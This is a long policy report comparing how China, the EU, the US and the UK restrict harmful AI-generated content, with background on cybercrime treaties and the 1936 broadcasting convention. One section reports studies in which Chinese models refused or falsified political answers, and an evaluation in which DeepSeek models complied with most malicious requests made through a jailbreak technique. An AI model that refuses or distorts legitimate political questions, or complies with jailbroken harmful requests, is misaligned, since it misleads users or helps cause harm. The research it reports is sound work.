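# Can democracies and autocracies agree on AI rules when they define harmful content differently?

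## Background: harmful content, cybercrime and kinds of international agreement

Democratic and authoritarian governments both say that people could use artificial intelligence (AI) to destabilise their societies. Programs that generate text, images, voices and video make it easy to fake a speech or a news report, and some governments want international rules against such fakes. But they disagree about which material is harmful. *Harmful content* means speech, images or other information that a government wants to restrict because of what it says or shows. Can governments that define harmful content differently still agree on rules that work? And do such rules make censorship and surveillance seem legitimate?

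Two governments might both propose to outlaw AI-made material that "destabilises society". One might mean a fake video in which a bank's chief executive announces that the bank cannot repay its depositors, which could start a run on the bank within hours. The other might mean a clip mocking its president, or an AI-written pamphlet that accuses ministers of theft. Both could agree to the same wording and then arrest people for quite different things.

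A single law can cover both meanings. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 made it a crime to publish information that the publisher knows to be false and that causes panic, chaos or violence. The same section covered false information likely to discredit a person's reputation. (The wording comes from *Content-related offences*, a teaching module of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, or UNODC.) The bank video would fall under the provision on panic. The provision on reputation could apply to an accusation against a minister, if a court decided that the accusation was false and its author knew it.

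### Three classes of offence

Cybercrime has no universally accepted definition, according to UNODC's module *Cybercrime in brief*. Lawyers usually sort the offences by the computer's role.

A cyber-dependent offence is a crime that people can commit only against or through computer systems, such as breaking into a company's network. A cyber-enabled offence is an ordinary crime that someone commits with the help of computers, such as email fraud or drug dealing through a website. A content-related offence is the publishing or sharing of certain information. Diplomats often treat content-related offences as a type of cyber-enabled offence. This matters in negotiations because a treaty that covers "crimes committed using computers" can then also cover speech.

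Among content-related offences, states come closest to agreeing on child sexual abuse material, but their laws still differ. UNODC cites a 2016 survey in which Brazil and Mexico, among others, criminalised drawings and cartoons, while Argentina and Chile punished only images of real children. These laws would also differ on whether an AI-generated picture that shows no real child is illegal. States agree much less on other content. Some states and treaties prohibit racist material and others do not, and rules on insults to religion or "undermining the state" vary even more.

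Agreement gets harder from one class to the next because proving the offence depends more on judging what someone said. A prosecutor can prove a break-in without judging what the intruder believed or wrote. Fraud requires a false statement, but it also leaves a victim with a measurable loss. In a content-related offence the message is the crime, so someone has to judge the message. The fake bank video could be either fraud or a content-related offence. If its maker had bet against the bank's shares, it is fraud, which most legal systems can already handle. If the maker just wanted to frighten people, it is a content-related offence, and countries' disagreements about harmful content apply.

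### How states help each other's investigations

Suppose the maker of the video lives abroad. With narrow exceptions, a state cannot enforce its criminal law outside its own territory, according to *Mutual Legal Assistance Obligations* (2022), a law-journal article. Its police cannot simply search a foreign server. They depend on *mutual legal assistance*, formal help between states in criminal cases, such as obtaining and handing over evidence. A prosecutor writes a request describing the facts and the evidence she needs, an official authority passes it to its counterpart abroad, and the police or courts there carry it out under their own law.

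The usual safeguard for a state that does not want to help with every foreign investigation is *dual criminality*, the rule that it helps only if the act is also a crime under its own law. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime (the Convention), which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which is not yet in force, contains a typical version. In the text that the Council of the EU published, a state may refuse to help if the act is not a crime under its own law, but it may also choose to help anyway. The test is whether both countries criminalize the act, even if they call the crime by different names.

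A request for the email records of someone who broke into a hospital's computers should go through, since both countries punish that. A request for the records of a blogger who mocked the requesting country's president can fail if the other country has no such crime. But requiring that the act be a crime in both countries protects the blogger only where their laws differ. If both jail people for insulting the president, they can exchange evidence about the blogger without difficulty. A treaty that obliges every party to create a particular offence also removes the safeguard for that offence, because the act is then a crime in all of them. This is a large part of why governments argue so hard about which offences a treaty lists.

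### When international law allows limits on speech

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, sets a test for restrictions on speech. *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* (Bannelier, 2023) reports that 173 countries had ratified the treaty by early 2023. Russia and the United States are parties. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it has not accepted the full obligations.

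Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, across borders. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains in detail. (The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor the Covenant. Its readings carry weight, though they do not bind states as the treaty itself does.)

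- **Legality.** The restriction must rest on a published law, precise enough that people can tell what it forbids, and the law may not leave officials free to decide as they please.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other purpose counts.
- **Necessity.** The government must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat, and must choose the least intrusive measure that would work. Lawyers often list this second part separately, as proportionality.

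A narrow ban on the fake bank video could pass. The law could describe the act exactly, preventing a panic is a plausible public-order aim, and the link between the video and the queue of depositors is direct. But the ban would have to stay narrow, because the UN Human Rights Committee warns against using treason or secrecy laws to suppress information of legitimate public interest, and considers it generally inappropriate for such laws to cover information about banking. A government that jailed a journalist for accurately reporting a bank's losses would therefore have a weak case, even if the report caused a run.

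Bans on criticising leaders fail the test almost regardless of their wording. The Committee considers all public figures, including heads of state, legitimately open to criticism and political opposition, and says that punishing a journalist solely for criticising the government can never be a necessary restriction. It also asks states to define offences such as "extremist activity" clearly, so that they do not restrict more speech than they need to.

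Both imaginary governments could still invoke this test, because "public order" and "national security" are broad terms that each would claim. They would differ mainly at the necessity stage, where a government has to produce evidence of a particular threat and the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone independent checks that evidence. Democracies also disagree among themselves about the limits. Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, and the United States ratified the Covenant with a reservation to that article to protect free speech.

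### Declarations, treaties, protocols and channels

Governments that want to act together can choose among several instruments, and these need very different amounts of agreement on definitions.

A declaration records shared views or intentions. It normally creates no legal duty, so leaders can issue one at the end of a summit without asking their parliaments, and they can leave its key words undefined. A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it after they sign. Judges and police have to apply a treaty on crimes, so undefined words in it become a practical problem.

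A protocol is a treaty that supplements an existing one and binds only the states that join it. In 2001 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, concluded the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which is open to countries outside Europe. In 2003 its members put rules on racist and xenophobic material into a separate protocol, so that a state could accept the rules on hacking without accepting the rules on speech, as the United States did. Negotiators are due to meet in January 2027 for the first session on a protocol to the UN Convention.

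A communication channel, such as a military hotline, lets states reach each other quickly. The parties need to agree on who answers and roughly which events justify a call, but they can disagree about almost everything else. Treaties can also include channels. Article 41 of the Convention, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires each party to name a contact point that police abroad can reach at any hour.

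### Democracy and autocracy as ends of a scale

Many countries lie somewhere between democracy and autocracy. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and groups countries as free, partly free or not free. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks country experts to rate many features of each political system, such as the fairness of elections and the independence of courts, and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. It also sorts countries into four types: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies (which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair), electoral democracies and liberal democracies. These scores and categories involve judgement, and a country near a boundary may be classified differently in different indices.

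A government's position on the scale only loosely predicts its diplomacy. *So Close, So Far* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024) describes two blocs in the talks on the Convention, one around Russia and China that wanted a broad list of crimes and another, aligned with the Budapest Convention, that wanted a short one. A group in between, including South Africa and Caribbean states, mainly wanted access to cooperation, training and technical help. Cultural labels are no more reliable as a guide. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that observers overstate the gulf between "Eastern" and "Western" values, and notes that Europe and the United States differ considerably over privacy. It accepts that some deep disagreements will remain, including the one that matters most for speech, over the proper relationship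 between the individual and the state.

### Two predictions

Optimists about agreement can draw on *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995). Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about basic principles can decide cases together because they settle on a particular outcome and a modest explanation for it. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. For example, one judge may think a police search was unlawful because it violated privacy and another because it violated property rights, but both can sign the same ruling.

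ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues apply this to East Asia's cooperation on AI with Europe and North America. They argue that states do not need a common philosophy if they can support the same practical norm for different reasons. One of their examples is human rights, where Buddhist and Western thinkers have reached similar norms from very different views of the person. Another is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is a poor precedent for agreement between rivals, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. They also respond to the philosopher Wong's objection that norms everyone can accept for their own reasons may be too "thin" to have any content. They reply that a norm with support from several traditions is sturdier than a norm with support from one. That seems right where each side endorses the norm itself, but it does not help if the sides endorse the same words and mean different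 things by them.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that the method suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable for now and the practical problem is urgent. They had in mind researchers who disagree over near-term and long-term AI risks, but their conditions and warnings also apply fairly well to governments that disagree about harmful content. They warn that such an agreement can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it can cut short a debate that might have led to something better. They call it the worst of both worlds when an agreement settles on vague principles, such as a call for "responsible AI development", and never reaches a concrete measure like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

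For the bank video, the optimistic prediction is that states could agree to punish one described act, such as faking a bank official's statement to trigger withdrawals. One government might support the rule to protect savers and another might support the same rule to protect its own reputation for competence.

The pessimistic prediction starts from the idea that diplomats who cannot agree on a definition can most easily reach consensus by leaving the word undefined, which lets each government define it at home. At the UN cybercrime talks in Vienna in January 2023, Russia, China and others proposed offences of extremism and of incitement to subversive activities, terms which, as Bannelier notes, have no internationally agreed definition. She warned that authoritarian governments could use these terms to prosecute opponents, and a ban on "disinformation" to remove criticism of government policy.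 Scholars use the term *digital authoritarianism* for governments' wider use of digital technology to surveil, censor or manipulate people in order to keep power. Bannelier and Lostri asked what a compromise would be worth between delegations that disagreed so completely.

Unlike researchers, who mostly waste their time when they agree on a vague principle, governments can each use police and courts to apply their own reading of it, and can cite the agreed international text in support.

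Both predictions are based on the idea that vagueness is the danger. They differ on whether governments with opposed ideas of harm will ever accept precise wording on speech, or will sign only when the wording is vague enough for everyone to accept.

### Two tests for any agreement

Two tests help decide between the predictions in a given case. The first is whether the parties reached a *workable agreement*, one that they act on and whose terms are precise enough for them to tell whether each is keeping it. Signatures are weak evidence of this. Better signs are new laws that match the text, replies to requests for evidence, or a hotline that someone answers.

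The other test is whether the agreement contributed to *legitimation*, which means making domestic censorship or surveillance look lawful or normal, or giving it practical help. A minister citing a UN text to defend a blogger's arrest would be a sign that the agreement lent legitimacy, and the use of foreign evidence against the blogger in court would be a sign that it gave practical help. The agreement's effect is hard to isolate when a government was already jailing its critics.

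An agreement that states comply with can still aid repression. A declaration too vague for anyone to break may still help a censor, and an efficient system for sharing evidence may work as well in a political prosecution as in a fraud case.

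## What China, the European Union and the United States forbid AI systems to produce

China gives AI companies a list of content that their models must not generate, and expects them to test for such content. The European Union (EU) mainly requires labels on AI output and relies on other laws to define what is illegal. The United States has few federal limits on AI output, because the First Amendment to its Constitution protects most speech, including much false speech.

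To compare the three sets of rules, suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video in which the country's head of government falsely announces his resignation. In one version, the maker posts it as real news. In the other, a caption labels it AI-made satire, and the joke is that he would never leave.

### China: a list and a pass mark

China's basic text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a university builds and keeps in the laboratory. Article 4 bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred,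 violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information". The Measures define none of these terms. They make the provider legally responsible, as a content producer, for what its model generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, gives more detail and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters, who included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, wrote it to support the official filing that services able to influence public opinion must complete. Of the 31 risks listed in an appendix, eight concern "socialist core values" and largely repeat Article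 4, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Under the suggested test, the company writes at least 2,000 questions that could provoke bad answers, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 and check the answers with software. In both checks, 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of another set of at least 500 questions that it should answer.

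That last set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail. Chatbots have to discuss the political system without harming the nation's image, which is a stricter requirement than staying silent and pushes companies towards the official account.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they measure compliance with undefined terms. Under the standard, each company sets its own criteria for recognising a risk and writes its own questions. None of the 31 items names weapons instructions, fraud or child sexual abuse, although a company could test for them under broader items such as violence, obscenity or "other content prohibited by laws". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that foreign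 regulators would recognise some of the risks in an earlier version of the standard, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information. But CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* points out that a related draft on training data includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule in its definition of safety.

Since 1 September 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have also required a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and add their own notice if they find it. If they find no hidden label but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. A user can ask a service for a file without the visible label, but the service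 must first explain the user's duty to label it and must keep the related logs for at least six months.

In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that Chinese regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and content that infringes the rights of minors. Most governments would object to at least some of this material, but the total does not show how many of the removed items were political.

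Other recent Chinese rules cover criticism. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that rules for content creators that took effect on 1 September 2026 ban "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". Such information can be true. Around the time of the announcement, police punished two people for posts mocking a village official.

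The resignation video, posted as real, would break several Chinese rules. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, ban using deep synthesis tools to make or spread fake news, disturb social order or harm the nation's image. Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, so the police could probably find the video's maker. The provider must also refute the rumour and report it. The Supreme People's Court added civil liability in September 2026. Making a recognisable digital replica of someone without consent infringes that person's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

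Chinese law would treat the satirical version little better. It requires the label, but a label does not make prohibited content legal, because the Interim Measures, the deep synthesis rules and the labelling rules contain no exception for satire. The leader would also have to consent to the use of his face and voice. In practice, the tool would probably refuse to make the video.

### The European Union: labels, and national law for the rest

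The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, provided that the national law is compatible with EU law. The act has no list of illegal content of its own, so the same post can be illegal in one member state and legal in another. In 2021, for example, Germany extended its heavier penalties for defaming politicians to cover insults. Platforms must handle notices of illegal content, and those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. That duty can cover disinformation that is legal, and American officials have attacked it as censorship.

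Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). People who use AI professionally also have to disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

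In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) interpreted this definition broadly. It includes invented people who could plausibly exist, but not an elephant driving a car, because nobody would believe it. The Commission also said that labelling content should not affect whether it is illegal. A deep fake that shows child abuse remains illegal when labelled, and the authorities have to judge it by the criminal law alone.

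Until recently, the AI Act's prohibitions concerned what people do with a system, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on what a system generates. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. Companies may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they intend to make the material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Like the Chinese approach, it makes the developer responsible for output, but its recitals describe the banned images in detail, including the parts of the body shown.

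If a political consultancy posted the resignation video as real, it would break the duty to disclose. The law firm Covington noted that under the Commission's draft guidelines, it does not matter whether the maker intended to deceive. A private person might claim the exemption for personal use, but it is narrow. The blog ravinote (2026) reports that under the draft, the exemption did not cover someone who publicly posts a deep fake of a mayor.

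Whether the video itself is illegal depends on other laws, such as those against fraud or defamation. In France, a 2018 law lets a judge order the removal of false information in the three months before a national election. Outside such cases, the video could well be legal everywhere in the EU apart from the missing label, though the largest platforms would still have to consider how it might affect an election.

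The disclosure duty is lighter for satire. Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explains that the maker only has to disclose the deep fake in a way that does not spoil the work. But the work must "evidently" be satire, and a deadpan resignation speech might not qualify, so a prominent label would be wise. A labelled video should be legal unless it breaks a national law on insults, and even a conviction under such a law might not stand. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body but binds all EU members, ruled that France had violated freedom of expression by convicting a man who waved a rude placard at President Nicolas Sarkozy. The court treated the placard as satire.

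### The United States: narrow crimes and a purchasing rule

The First Amendment limits only the government, so an American AI company can make its chatbot refuse any subject, but Congress can rarely require it to. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to treat false statements as a general exception to free speech. The existing exceptions include fraud, defamation, true threats, obscenity, child sexual abuse material and incitement to imminent lawless action. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that it was.

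The main US federal law on AI-made images is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the person shown is an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and images that are a matter of public concern are exempt. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the EU's new ban, the Act does not penalize the developer of the image generator.

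An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology that distorts output. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies to write these principles into contracts. The order is the closest American counterpart to China's core-values list, since the government is deciding which political slant counts as a defect. But a company can avoid the rule by not selling to the government, and the order does not penalize it for what its public chatbot produces. The order could still affect public chatbots if companies find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers.

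No federal law specifically forbids the resignation video, even when the maker presents it as real. A prosecutor would have to charge the maker with something else, such as fraud. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The federal communications regulator fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under rules against falsified caller ID. A state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

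Satirical deep fakes have even stronger legal protection in the United States, although some states have tried to regulate them. By 2025 more than two dozen states had laws on deep fakes in elections. California's 2024 law allowed parody only with a prominent disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down the law for violating the First Amendment. The EU, by contrast, requires at least a discreet notice on satirical deep fakes.

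### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 places Britain somewhere between the EU and the United States. Under the Act, people commit an offence if they send a message they know to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. During the riots of August 2024, a man in Derby received three months in prison for falsely claiming on a livestream that rioters were chasing him.

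Someone who released the resignation video to cause panic could fall under this offence. Someone who only wanted to embarrass the prime minister probably would not, though prosecutors could consider a separate offence of foreign interference if he was working for a foreign state. Clearly labelled satire would be legal, since it is not presented as true.

These differences have caused disputes. In August 2025 the American message board 4chan sued Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, in a US court, arguing that British rules could not override its First Amendment rights. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

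### How the models answer political questions

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and to American models from OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for inciting subversion, as a Japanese scientist.

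The cause of the false answers is unclear. The models' training text may have been censored and lacked information about who Liu was. But the Chinese models were more restrictive in English too, where censored sources should matter less, which suggests that developers had also tuned them to avoid these subjects. The study covered only questions about China, so its refusal rates cannot show which models are more open in general. It also tested older models from before the 2025 standard took effect, though China had issued similar technical requirements in February 2024.

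In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. When the center made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

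So a model could be guarded about Chinese politics and still help with requests that almost every government considers dangerous. That fits the standard, which lists political content in detail but has no item on weapons. The result may also reflect how much each company spent on safety, and one company's models cannot represent a country. The center is also not neutral, because the US government regards DeepSeek as a rival.

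In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Sander Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries for information on political figures, in all six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals and error messages as hard censorship, and answers that left out or played down important facts as soft censorship. Both kinds appeared in models from every group, though mostly on subjects sensitive to the provider's home audience. Western companies also restrict political answers, but usually by choice. In 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections, though no law required it to. A weakness of the method is that, to detect soft censorship, researchers have to decide which facts a complete answer should include, and that decision is itself open to political dispute.

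### Where the lists overlap

The rules come closest on acts with an identifiable victim. All three jurisdictions punish child sexual abuse material and fraud, and all three give people some remedy against fake intimate images of themselves. This overlap probably helps explain why the UN cybercrime convention includes offences on child abuse material and on intimate images. The laws still differ on sexual images made without a real child. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show minors, and federal law now covers computer-made images that viewers cannot distinguish from pictures of a real child. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal to extend their criminal law to AI-made abuse material, MLex reported in *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*. China bans pornography in general, so it does not need to make these distinctions.

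Weapons instructions are a less clear case because the laws depend on purpose. US law punishes teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends them to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use them that way. EU law has a similar offence tied to terrorism. China punishes teaching criminal methods, and a government-backed 2024 AI safety framework lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Chemistry textbooks are legal in all three, so an agreement would have to specify which help is dangerous, not just name the subject.

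Governments sometimes use the same words in their rules on political content but forbid different things. Every government opposes "extremism", but in 2017 the Chinese region of Xinjiang adopted regulations that treated face veils and "irregular" beards as signs of it. Rules on religion can be confusing in the same way. European laws mostly protect believers from incitement to hatred, although some countries go further, and Denmark banned the improper treatment of holy books in 2023. China's standard also bans discrimination based on belief. But a Chinese draft of rules for AI companions would have barred content involving "illegal religious activities", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). That category can include worship outside state-approved churches and mosques. The final rules took effect in July 2026, according to the Economic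 Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

Political falsehood matters most for the negotiations because China, which already bans spreading AI-made false information, has proposed making it an international offence. The EU would agree to some labels and some narrow offences, but the US Constitution would limit what the United States could accept.

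| Content | China | European Union | United States | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Illegal, along with all pornography | Illegal; ban on AI systems that make it since December 2026 | Illegal, including realistic AI images | Strong, except for drawings and clearly fictional children |
| Intimate images without consent | Violates rights to likeness, privacy and reputation | Ban on AI systems that make realistic ones since December 2026 | Crime to publish; platforms have 48 hours to remove | Strong on publication, weaker on developers' duties |
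| Fraud | Crime; providers of deep synthesis tools need anti-fraud systems | Crime under national laws | Crime | Strong |
| Weapons instructions | Crime to teach criminal methods | Crime when the purpose is terrorism | Crime when the teacher intends or knows of a planned violent crime | Good where the harmful purpose is clear |
| Political falsehood | Ban on fake news and "false and harmful information" | Mostly legal; labels, duties for large platforms, some national bans | Mostly protected speech | Weak outside fraud and defamation |
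| "Extremism" | Ban, with no definition in the AI rules | Bans on terrorist content and incitement to hatred or violence | Protected unless it incites imminent lawless action | Direct incitement to violence only |
| Subversion | Ban that reaches peaceful criticism | Crimes of violent overthrow in national laws | Peaceful advocacy protected | None on peaceful speech |
| Religion | Bans on discrimination by belief and on unapproved religious activity | Ban on incitement to hatred of believers; a few national laws on insult | Protected, including blasphemy | Weak |

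## Earlier agreements between states that defined the harm differently: broadcasting, terrorism and Interpol

Rival governments have tried several times to write common rules on false news, "extremism" and political crime. In 1936, 28 states signed a treaty against harmful radio broadcasts, but it changed very little. In 2001 the UN Security Council ordered every country to outlaw terrorism without defining it. Most countries changed their laws as a result, and some governments used the new laws against journalists. Interpol, the international police organisation, has spent decades separating ordinary suspects from political ones for members that disagree about the difference, with mixed results.

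### Radio propaganda and the Geneva convention of 1936

Early radio listeners could pick up foreign stations, and governments soon complained about the broadcasts. In 1931 Germany and Poland promised that their broadcasts would not damage good relations between them. According to Goldberg's *Transnational Communication and Defamatory Speech* (2006), the agreement apparently grew out of a German broadcast from a circus where clowns told anti-Polish jokes.

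Poland also wanted a wider treaty. *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986) traces the idea to "moral disarmament", the belief among diplomats at the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, that countries would not give up weapons while their newspapers stirred up hatred. In September 1931 Poland suggested punishing people who wrote false and tendentious reports and creating an international disciplinary tribunal for journalists. Sweden suggested that in a crisis, states should try to suppress propaganda meant to prevent a peaceful settlement. A League committee broadly agreed with Sweden but left this duty out of its draft because national press laws differed too much. Radio was probably easier to agree on than newspapers because so many governments ran or licensed the stations.

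The League's *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), a treaty of 23 September 1936, put four main duties on its parties. Article 1 required each party to stop broadcasts from its territory that could incite people to "acts incompatible with the internal order or the security" of any party's territory. Article 2 covered incitement to war. Article 3 covered false statements likely to harm international understanding, if the broadcaster knew or should have known they were false, and required prompt correction even of honest mistakes. Article 4 required parties to make sure stations verified their news about international relations, especially in a crisis.

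The drafters did not define "internal order". A broadcast urging soldiers to mutiny would clearly have threatened it, but in a dictatorship so might a programme encouraging people to demand elections. Article 3 was narrower because it covered only false statements, but governments often disagree about facts too. Article 7 therefore let either side take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or an international court, so that a government complaining about a foreign station would not be the only judge of its complaint.

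Several governments signed only after limiting their commitments. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right to stop propaganda that threatened its internal order "by all possible means" if the treaty's procedure was too slow. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts. The Soviet Union said that the treaty created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. A British Foreign Office official worried that controlling the BBC's news would look like censorship. In July 1937, Viscount Cranborne, who had signed for Britain, assured Parliament that Articles 3 and 4 did not affect the right of propaganda and only prohibited "falsehoods on questions of fact" (Hansard, 1937).

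The states whose propaganda worried the others most stayed out. Italy withdrew its delegation the day before the signing and Hungary withheld its signature, the Poverty Bay Herald reported in *Influence of Radio* (1936). Germany, Japan and the United States did not sign either. The treaty took effect on 2 April 1938, according to the UN's treaty register (*International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*). About 20 states had joined when war broke out in Europe in September 1939. Goldberg cites some historians who accuse Britain of breaking its commitments within a few years, partly by planning to broadcast German-language programmes into Germany from Radio Luxembourg. But Germany was not a party, so most of the treaty's duties did not protect it.

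### The Soviet revival

In December 1954 the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty in 1936 but still not ratified it, asked the UN to revive it and invite more states to join. The American delegate objected that Articles 1 to 4 were an invitation to censorship and that nobody had a criterion for judging whether a statement was correct, according to the UN General Assembly's *Third Committee, 608th Meeting* (1954). He also complained that the treaty did not ban jamming, and said that the Soviet bloc had more than 1,500 stations used only for that purpose.

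Ten days later, the UN General Assembly's resolution *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1954) asked for a draft protocol that offered something to both sides. States would refrain from slandering other peoples by radio and would stop interfering with the reception of foreign broadcasts. Goldberg writes that the UN circulated a draft and governments did nothing with it.

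Communist governments eventually joined the old text, without the ban on jamming. Bulgaria acceded on 17 May 1972 and the Soviet Union ratified on 3 February 1983. Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed between September 1984 and July 1985. All seven refused to let another party take them to arbitration or court under Article 7 without their consent. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Mongolia also claimed a right to take measures to protect their interests if others broke the treaty or harmed them in some other way. Britain rejected the Soviet reservation on Article 7 and said the claim about protective measures would be incompatible with the purpose of the treaty if the Soviet Union meant it to have legal effect.

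Under these reservations, a Soviet official could describe a Russian-language BBC programme as a threat to internal order, cite the treaty, and jam the programme, and no court could examine the claim unless the Soviet government agreed.

Four Western parties withdrew from the treaty. According to the United Nations register, the Netherlands gave notice on 10 October 1982, France on 13 April 1984, Australia on 17 May 1985 and Britain on 24 July 1985. France said the treaty seemed incompatible with its law of July 1982, which had ended the state's broadcasting monopoly. The Dutch notice came three weeks after the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Moscow had approved ratification, though the timing may be a coincidence. In August 1985 the United States welcomed the withdrawals and said that communist states had rejected compulsory arbitration while claiming a right to jam broadcasts.

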